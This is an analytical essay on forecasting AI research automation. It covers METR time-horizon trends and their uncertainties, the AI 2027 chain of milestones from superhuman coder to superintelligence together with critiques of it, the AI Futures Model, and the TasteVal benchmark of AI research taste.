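Recent horizon measurements have very wide uncertainty intervals. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months later, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks that could measure the limit of its ability. The human completion times were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

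Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

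Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time in METR's fit at 129 days as of October 2026, with an interval from 104 to 158. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the pace has changed over the years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and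 210 over the longer record.

All these figures describe one mix of tasks, and the differences between kinds of task are larger than the statistical uncertainty. In July 2025 METR compared horizons across nine benchmarks and found that they differed by a factor of more than 100. Horizons were an hour or more on many reasoning and coding tests, but about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen. The trends were similarly exponential in most domains but started from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

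Even within software, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons differ widely between kinds of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he looked at tasks that an AI can easily check for itself and that need few new ideas, such as building a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks was somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of only about 4, and thought that well over 100 was plausible.

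Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write many tests and work against them until its budget runs out. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, and the AI fixes it. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks that can be checked this way. Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years each, and the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, where the starting point was already well optimized and progress depended on good ideas, it did between a few days' and a little over a week's worth.

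Greenblatt estimated that horizons on work picked at random inside AI companies are only a half to a third as long as those on METR's suite, which makes them 40 to 60 times shorter than on the easily checked tasks. METR's original 2025 paper already contained a similar warning. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, points out that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of METR's longer tasks.

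*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much larger and growing. Naam, a technology writer, converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on September 1, his conversion gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate is roughly 12 minutes.

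Some of that difference probably comes from the 80% requirement, because METR's tasks are designed to be solvable and real requests may not be. If one in five requests at a company is impossible as stated, no AI can succeed on more than 80% of them, and its measured 80% horizon stays close to zero however good it gets. Naam discusses this objection, among others. His comparison is still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can give an AI without checking its work.

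For forecasting, it helps to convert each of these factors into time. If a horizon doubles every d days, one that is k times too short needs d × log₂(k) more days to catch up. The table uses METR's doubling time of 129 days.

| Source of the spread | Factor | Time to make it up |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error in human task times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |
| Random company tasks against METR's suite (Redwood Research) | 2–3 | 4–7 months |
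| Opus 4.6, one end of the 95% interval to the other (Cotra) | 12 | 15 months |
| Easily checked software against METR's suite (Redwood Research) | 20 | 18 months |
| ECI-based horizons against OpenAI's internal ones (Naam) | 33 | 21 months |
| Highest domain against lowest, 2025 (METR) | over 100 | over 28 months |

A 20-fold error shifts a forecast by a year and a half, which matters a great deal when choosing between 2027 and 2029 but hardly at all when choosing between 2030 and 2060. Converting the error into time this way assumes that the lagging skill improves as fast as the leading one. If horizons on messy work double every eight months, a 20-fold shortfall takes almost three years to make up.

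The time horizon that an automated coder would need is also uncertain. In early 2026, after Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he had adopted. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists this change among the reasons his median for the automated coder milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

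### One general factor or several

Each of these scales treats AI capability as mostly one thing, and there is decent evidence for that. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of dozens of language models on standard benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Models that were better at one kind of test were usually better at the others. An obvious mechanism is that more computation and better training methods improve many skills at once. METR's finding that horizons in different domains grow at similar rates is also roughly what a common cause would produce.

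Using a common factor is also practical, because forecasters have data on perhaps only a few dozen leading AI models. A forecast with a separate trend for every skill could fit all of that data and still fail to predict later results.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though. Among children between two and twelve, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among children who are all exactly ten. AI models released over several years are like the mixed-age group. Almost every skill improved over that time, so any two skills will correlate, even if separate teams improved them by separate methods. To interpret an out-of-order arrival, a forecaster needs to know whether a model that is unusually good at one skill *for its date* is also unusually good at the others, which is closer to comparing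 children of the same age.

The benchmarks are also a biased sample of work. Their designers need tasks that a computer can score and that current models neither ace nor fail completely, and companies train models on whatever a computer can score. The ECI and the time horizon share this bias, so when both speed up at once, as they did in 2024, the agreement may reflect the bias as much as a general improvement.

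Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continues at its exponential pace on tasks with checkable answers, but that models did poorly on METR's November tasks, which lack such answers. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

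Greenblatt thinks judgment is also improving more slowly. He suspects it comes mostly from pretraining, the first phase of training on huge amounts of text, unless a company has trained a model heavily in the relevant domain. He estimates that pretraining is progressing at a half to a third of the overall pace. If that is right, the gap between the skills will keep widening until something changes, and any fixed correction to a horizon will soon become inaccurate.

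My best reading of this evidence for a forecaster

 is that skills share much of their pace but not their level. A surprisingly strong result on checkable software is then good evidence about other checkable software and weaker evidence about choosing research directions. Greenblatt's own response was in between. He nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. Part of his reason was that AI in general had beaten his expectations. But he also judged that not much of today's AI research consists of the tasks on which he had seen the 20-fold gap, so he expected other work to become the bottleneck quickly.

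Even with a perfect general scale, forecasters would still have to work out which scores correspond to which milestones. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson noted that a moderate rise in ECI had recently produced a large rise in the amount of AI research labor. He moved strongly toward shorter timelines, partly because AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized. He was surprised by what AI could do at a given score, as well as by how fast scores were rising.

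### METR's simpler model

Even apart from differences between skills, extrapolation might fail because the trend speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and an automated coder is 20 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, the milestone arrives in 80 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it arrives in 35 months, and if each takes 10% more, in 229 months, or 19 years. The early data would look much the same in all three cases, particularly with uncertainty intervals as wide as those on recent models.

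Doublings may get easier because an AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep working on a task of any length, so its horizon would rise sharply at some point. Greenblatt believes this has already begun for easily checked software. Cotra makes the related argument that a year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter ones, so AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work well might make progress on projects of any size. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole.

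METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, addresses this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing only the one governing whether doublings get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that parameter.

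His own model has 8 parameters and leaves the time horizon out. It tracks f, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can automate:

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)ᵛ)

Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation responds to further progress. People work only on the remaining tasks, so a staff of fixed size gets through 1/(1 − f) times as much work. That is twice as much at 50% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. The extra work improves the algorithms, which raises E and so raises f further.

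Kwa assumed that AI could automate 25–50% of tasks in January 2026 and that algorithmic efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. He also assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. These were educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. His median date for 99% automation was late 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

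The range for v is wider than it sounds, since going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousand times as much effective compute at the fast end and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. Yet effective compute grows so quickly in the model that, in Kwa's sensitivity tests, slow automation alone pushes the median past 2036 only near the slow end of the range. That is a big improvement on a swing of 21 years, though some of it comes from Kwa's deliberate choice to rule out the accelerating horizon growth that makes the AI Futures Model so sensitive. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years but thought it probably couldn't be done, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

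Kwa's model also has no separate variable for research taste. It tracks only f, the fraction of tasks AI can automate, and counts all tasks the same, so it can't represent an AI coder and an AI researcher arriving in an unexpected order. Suppose AI can automate half of all tasks, and then an extra 1% unexpectedly becomes automatable. In the model, the change from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 13% more effective compute, at a middling value of v. If the extra 1% is routine coding, that may be about right. If it is the judgment that forecasters expected AI to automate last, it will save people almost the same amount of work this year, but the slowest stage of automation, from 98% to 99% and beyond, may be much shorter than the curve implies.

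## The AI 2027 chain from superhuman coder to superintelligence

Unlike Kwa's model, the forecast behind *AI 2027* has separate milestones for coding and for research as a whole. It was published in April 2025 in two parts. One predicts when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The other assumes an SC arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario, and estimates how soon three further milestones would follow. The AI Futures Project has since replaced both parts with a newer model, but the original is simple enough to check by hand.

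### The four milestones

A company has a superhuman coder (SC) once it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Coding here means writing, running and monitoring experiments, but not deciding which ones to run. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same thresholds for the whole job of the company's best researcher.

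Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), by how much more valuable its work is than an SAR's. They count the doublings in value between the work of an AI version of the company's median researcher and that of an SAR, then place the SIAR twice that many doublings beyond the SAR. If an SAR's work were worth 4 times the median researcher's (two doublings), an SIAR's would be worth 16 times the SAR's (four doublings). Artificial superintelligence (ASI) meets roughly the same standard on every cognitive task.

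| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median, 80% interval) | Date (median, 80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| ASI | 2,000 | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

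The multipliers measure how much AI help speeds up software progress on a fixed supply of hardware. Lifland told AXRP that these estimates informed the spacing of the milestones in the story, which reaches ASI in December 2027, four months before the median.

### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when the SC would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, assuming the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland thought an SC would need a horizon of about 10 working years on METR's tasks, partly because those tasks leave out so much of what makes real work difficult, while Jurkovic thought it would need a month and a half. They then added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap, subtracted about one month because companies have models before they release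 them, and shortened the result to allow for AI help.

Both medians came out in 2027 anyway. Lifland's horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which takes a little over six more doublings to reach. At a steady 4.5 months each, those doublings would add more than two years. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic a 40% chance, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, the extra doublings would add less than eight months, not counting any speedup from AI help, because each would take only about a month by then.

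The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps. The forecasters measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates.

| Gap (median, months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
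| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Since each of these milestones includes all the earlier ones, the SC is itself the top of a smaller chain with a fixed order.

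FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to master month-long projects slightly sooner than the others did. They differed from the others about everything after that, and their estimates for the remaining gaps total 62 months, compared with Lifland's 24.5. The largest disagreement is about feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. A real project has no such score, and the people who commissioned it may change what they want from month to month.

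Lifland answered that an AI able to finish long projects would already have handled many vague subtasks along the way. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him without having the real-world effect he would have expected. His 80% interval for this gap went up to 45 months. The difference METR and Greenblatt later found between checkable and messy work supports FutureSearch's concern, though not necessarily its 18-month figure.

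After adjusting for factors outside the models, such as wars and the economy, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC), Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. All three put the 10th percentile in 2026 or 2027. In *Comments on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's authors defended its earlier date by saying that every author gave at least a 20% chance of an SC by 2027, and that the FutureSearch forecasters were not among the authors.

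### From coding to research

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to learn to run experiments before learning to choose them, because there is plenty of code to train on and code is easier to check than research decisions. The definitions guarantee only that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can't come before a superhuman coder (SC).

One reason for their 15% chance of a zero gap was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Another was that great engineers and great scientists might share the skills of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know. An AI that had learned the engineer's job might then need to learn very little more to do the scientist's.

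In the other 85% of cases, the first SC lacks some ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that people could train that ability with new exercises that needed no more computing power than the SC's had, which would take human engineers about two years. An AI might practice replicating papers, for example, or predicting the results of experiments before they run. They gave another 30% chance that such training would need much more computing power, perhaps because it involves large teams of agents working on long projects. Researchers would then have to make the algorithms more efficient first, and the work would take humans alone about five years.

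The last 30% covers cases where the obstacle is scientific. An automated researcher may need to learn from far fewer examples than an automated coder does, or it may need a new way to learn when nobody can say which answer was right. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed about five years. They thought such problems take years but not decades, because game-playing AI had overcome comparable ones in the decade or so after AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

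All of these guesses assume an SC in March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that most obstacles serious enough to prevent an SAR in 2027 would have prevented an SC that year too. Someone who expects the SC in 2032 can't just add the same four years, because an SC that late would suggest that one of those obstacles exists.

### The later gaps and the multipliers

For the gap from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a rule of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of all the research effort ever spent improves AI by the same proportion. They assumed that the world would have put in 10 years' worth of effort, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matched the median company researcher. Getting from there to an SAR would take 5 more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The SIAR is twice as far again, so it needs two more multiplications by 1.5:

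15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 = 18.75 years, or about 19

The same rule explains why the interval is so wide. If the step from median researcher to SAR takes 1 year, the next gap is 2.3 years, and if it takes 25, the next gap is nearly 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland put ASI another one and a half jumps of this size beyond the SIAR. They thought the million-year upper end for the last gap was probably too high, but that software progress on fixed hardware could conceivably slow drastically.

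Kokotajlo and Lifland based the SC's multiplier of 5 on a list of ways abundant coding would help. They guessed that an SC would speed up coding about 100-fold, but research would still have to wait for experiments to run and for people to decide what to try next. A company could still concentrate its computing power on the best project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruined one. Their guesses for the gains on the list multiplied to 5.8.

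An extended version of the same list gave a multiplier of 417 for the SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland considered too high, so they relied on surveys and rough adjustments instead. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, and the survey answers implied that this would cut their gain to about sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers might multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best might multiply it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then roughly halved the product, to 26, because the AIs would mostly be copies with the same blind spots. A second calculation, from interviews with five current or former AI company employees, gave 24.

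The higher multipliers are based on even less evidence. Eight friends of the forecasters who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster a company would progress if everyone in it were as good as its best people. For research taste alone, the median estimate was 3.25 times as fast as with median staff. An SIAR is two such steps above an SAR, so its multiplier is about ten times as high. For ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by a further 8.

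The AI 2027 simulation left out uncertainty about the speedup multipliers. Its 80% intervals for the dates therefore reflect only uncertainty about how long each step would take humans alone, and they would be wider if they reflected both. If every multiplier were half as large, every gap would last twice as long.

### Checking the first gap

The calendar time for each gap depends on how the multiplier rises between the two milestones. In the simulation it rises by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so it gets from 5 to about 11 during the first two human-only years of work and from 11 to 25 during the other two. If H is the human-only time, and a and b are the multipliers at the start and end, then

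calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the first gap, this gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 0.40 years, or about five months. The first half of the work takes more than twice as long as the second because AI speeds up the work less early on. The published median is a little shorter, at 0.3 years, because it includes the 15% of runs with no gap.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
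|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |
| To SAR without a full SC (illustrative) | 4 | 2 to 25 | 0.73 |

The forecast compresses 118 years of human-only research into three gaps that total about ten months. The first gap accounts for only 3% of that research but nearly half the calendar time. An error of one human-only year in that gap moves the final date by about five weeks, while the same error in the last gap moves it by less than a day.

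The bottom row assumes that the same four years of work remain but full coding automation has not arrived, so the multiplier starts at an illustrative 2 instead of 5. The gap grows to almost nine months. About two-thirds of that time passes before the multiplier reaches 5, though little more than a third of the work gets done in that period.

### What a skip removes

If the first SC arrives on time in March 2027 and is already an SAR, the four human-only years disappear and every later date comes about five months earlier. But the gap can also disappear because the SC is late. If coding is the last skill AI masters, both milestones could arrive together in late July, with the SAR on time and the SC almost five months late. Subtracting five months from the later dates would then be wrong.

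In the simulation, a short gap between the SC and the SAR tends to shorten the gap between the SAR and the SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland set a correlation of 0.8 between the human-only time from SC to SAR and the time from median researcher to SAR. If going from median researcher to SAR took two years instead of five, the rule of diminishing returns would put the SIAR 5.3 human-only years after the SAR instead of 19, and the calendar gap would fall from three and a half months to one month. This makes sense if the first gap was short because research skills were easy to build, but much less sense if it was short because coding was unusually hard.

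An AI could also become very good at research before anyone has a full SC. In that case a forecaster who skips the coder milestone loses both the date from which the chain starts and the fivefold help that the SC would have provided. Suppose a company already has an AI with a multiplier of 2, and four human-only years of work remain before an SAR. Its SAR arrives at the same time as the original chain's only if the company has this AI by about November 2026, four months before the SC was due. If it gets the AI later than that, the route without an SC is slower, even though it has one milestone fewer. (The SAR would still have to code at a superhuman level when it arrived, so some of the four years would have to go into coding.)

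Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes a mild version of this. They expected AI to match the overall value of a median company researcher zero to three months before the first superhuman coder. An AI could therefore do ordinary research work before reaching the superhuman standard in coding, but the chain has no separate milestone for that ability.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, examines the part of the forecast that predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. It mainly criticizes the version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by early 2029 whatever its starting length. Another critic had changed the starting horizon from 15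 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

The AI Futures Project argued in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. It also defended the general shape of the curve, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings would never reach.

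That is a good argument for doublings getting faster at some point, but a forecaster can't use it to work out when the speedup starts or how large it is. Lifland later estimated how much easier each doubling is than the one before, without first checking what his estimates implied for the model. His estimates were about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. He still preferred a single percentage for simplicity.

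titotal also ran the model backward and found that it put the progress multiplier for 2022 at about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. The cause was a bug. The code averaged the multipliers themselves on a logarithmic scale when it should have averaged only their excess over 1. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, it therefore gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing this moved the median for the SC back by nine months. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, Lifland's median in the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

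The same correction hardly changes the gaps between milestones above the SC, lengthening the first from 0.40 years to 0.41. But the later SC date delays every subsequent milestone by the same 27 months if the gaps stay as they were.

titotal's other complaints included the RE-Bench step. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past scores and then entered their own dates in the simulation, which differed from the fitted one. The AI Futures Project agreed that the write-up had been unclear and dropped RE-Bench from its next model, though it defended the use of judgment. titotal had also pointed out that the gaps after RE-Bench are guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, with no data to check them against. Nothing in the reply changes that. The group's defense is that people have to make decisions about AI in any case, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than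 intuition alone.

### Newman's bottlenecks

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman objects to the multipliers. Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If 4% of the work continues at its old pace, the whole can go at most 25 times as fast. For a 250-fold speedup, at most 0.4% of the work can continue at its old pace, and for a 2,000-fold speedup, at most 0.05%. Newman pointed out that besides running experiments, people developing AI collect and clean data, design tests and manage training runs. Some of these activities will probably be harder to automate than others.

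Kokotajlo and Lifland had answered a simpler version of this in their forecast. They imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes up half of researchers' time. By simple accounting, the speedup could be at most twofold, but better experiments could more than double the rate of progress. This AI gains these skills in the opposite order from the one they expected. Newman objected to that order, since choosing experiments is an advanced skill that would probably come well after carrying them out.

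In the discussion below Newman's post, Greenblatt argued that the milestones' definitions already rule the problem out. An SAR has to beat people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research, and it works 30 times as fast, so no part of the job stays at human speed. Lifland allowed that an SAR might be somewhat worse than people at a few activities. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was a better reason to doubt the speedups.

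Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* and withdrew the argument. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do, but the forecasters meant one that does nearly everything that goes into improving AI. An AI that broad should take longer to build, though, and people would have to build it without an SAR's help. He also still doubted a 2,000-fold speedup, because even minor obstacles would prevent it.

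The breadth of the milestones also affects their spacing. Lifland argued in the same exchange that months-long coding projects, like most other long projects, are often vague and hard to check along the way. He therefore expected AI to automate coding only a little before the fuzzier skills. On this view, an SC is much closer to a general intelligence than its name suggests, so it should arrive later, and the chance that it is already an SAR should be higher than 15%.

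### How much AI help is worth

FutureSearch's forecasters also expected slower progress after the SC. Their median for the first gap was 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. For the second gap they gave one year, again compared with 0.3, even though they thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years rather than 19. With the multipliers of 25 and 250, 11.5 human-only years would take about two months. FutureSearch must therefore have expected a much smaller speedup from AI, roughly 10-fold compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 60-fold or so.

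Kokotajlo and Lifland published these estimates beside their own without arguing against them in detail. They generally argue for high multipliers because the best researchers seem to get several times as much out of the same computing power as typical ones, with no sign that this levels off at the top of the human range. Greenblatt found this extrapolation plausible but aggressive. He thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance expected slower progress than in *AI 2027*. With smaller multipliers, skipping a milestone saves more time. If the multipliers for the SC and SAR were 2.5 and 12.5, the four years of human-only work between them would take almost ten months, and an SC that was already an SAR would save all of that time.

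## Research taste ahead of full coding automation

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to guess the time between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, calculates this gap by modeling coding and research taste as separate skills that both improve as effective compute grows. The gap is how much longer AI's taste takes to match the best human researcher's after AI has taken over coding, so it is short if AI's taste is already good by then.

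### Two skills on one scale

As effective compute rises in the model, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The automated coder (AC) arrives when AIs working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as today's human coders would without AI.

For taste, the forecasters rank AI among human researchers. They give the median researcher at an AI company a score of 1 and assume that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In Eli Lifland's original settings, the best researcher in a thousand scores 3.7, which means getting 3.7 times as much value out of each experiment. That person is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation is worth a factor of about 1.5. AI climbs the same scale steadily:

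AI's taste in standard deviations = starting point + slope × log(effective compute)

Nobody had measured the slope. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the average taste of the resulting group multiplies the company's research output. An AI with median taste raises the average by only 12%, because it is better than only half the staff, and mostly not by much. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one as good as the best researcher in a thousand more than triples it. These gains begin before the AC arrives, and they speed up all software progress, including in coding.

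A SAR needs both skills. Its taste must match the best researcher's, and it must also qualify as an AC, so

date of the SAR = the later of (date of the AC, date AI's taste matches the best researcher's)

This SAR doesn't need the extra speed and numbers that *AI 2027* required. *AI 2027* added up the times between milestones, while in the newer model the SAR arrives as soon as both the AC and top-level taste exist. If top-level taste arrives first, the gap between the AC and the SAR is zero, and getting taste earlier still would bring the SAR forward only by speeding up the work on coding.

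The forecasters also correlate the two skills across simulation runs, so runs with fast progress in coding tend to have fast progress in taste. They didn't publish a figure for this correlation. In 17% of all runs, improvements in taste alone made research accelerate at least as sharply after full automation as in *AI 2027*. The share was 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. The difference comes partly from the correlation and partly from other settings that make AI help more valuable both before and after the coder. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that an early coder should be associated with a short gap afterward, since a late coder would have far more computing power available.

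This model keeps some of the old order. The SAR can't come before the AC, and since coding and research taste both depend on effective compute, AI can't improve at one without improving at the other. Less obviously, the model ties the whole taste curve to the coding curve, because forecasters set the starting point for taste by guessing how good it will be on the day the AC arrives. In a run where the AC arrives later, AI also acquires taste later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about taste. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI matches the median company researcher's taste in May 2030, and by then it is making coding about ten times as fast.

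### Measuring taste without coding

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October 2026, was the first direct measurement of research taste. It tested how well AI designs experiments and learns from them when somebody else does the coding. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as curating training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an unused example. In it, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The supply ranges from 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese to 12 million of Zulu. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages, weighted equally.

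The AI under test only describes experiments and reads the reports. A second AI, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them. If a description is too vague to carry out, the second AI has to send it back instead of filling the gaps with its own judgment. Other AIs check the messages in both directions. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

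Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field, then did the tasks by instructing the same coding agent, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or an AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then ran 20 models released since 2023, with six attempts at each task.

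They score a model mainly by its compute multiplier. If the experts needed 40 hours on the chip to reach a score that a model reached in 20, its multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. A multiplier of 2 therefore means the same result in half the time, which is also what doubling taste does in the AI Futures Model. (Very weak and very strong models are hard to compare with the experts directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.)

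| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result relative to experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 (0.18–0.61) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
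| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide, mainly because a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude from task to task and there are only eight tasks. The same tasks raise or lower all the models' scores together, so the trend is more certain than any single score. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

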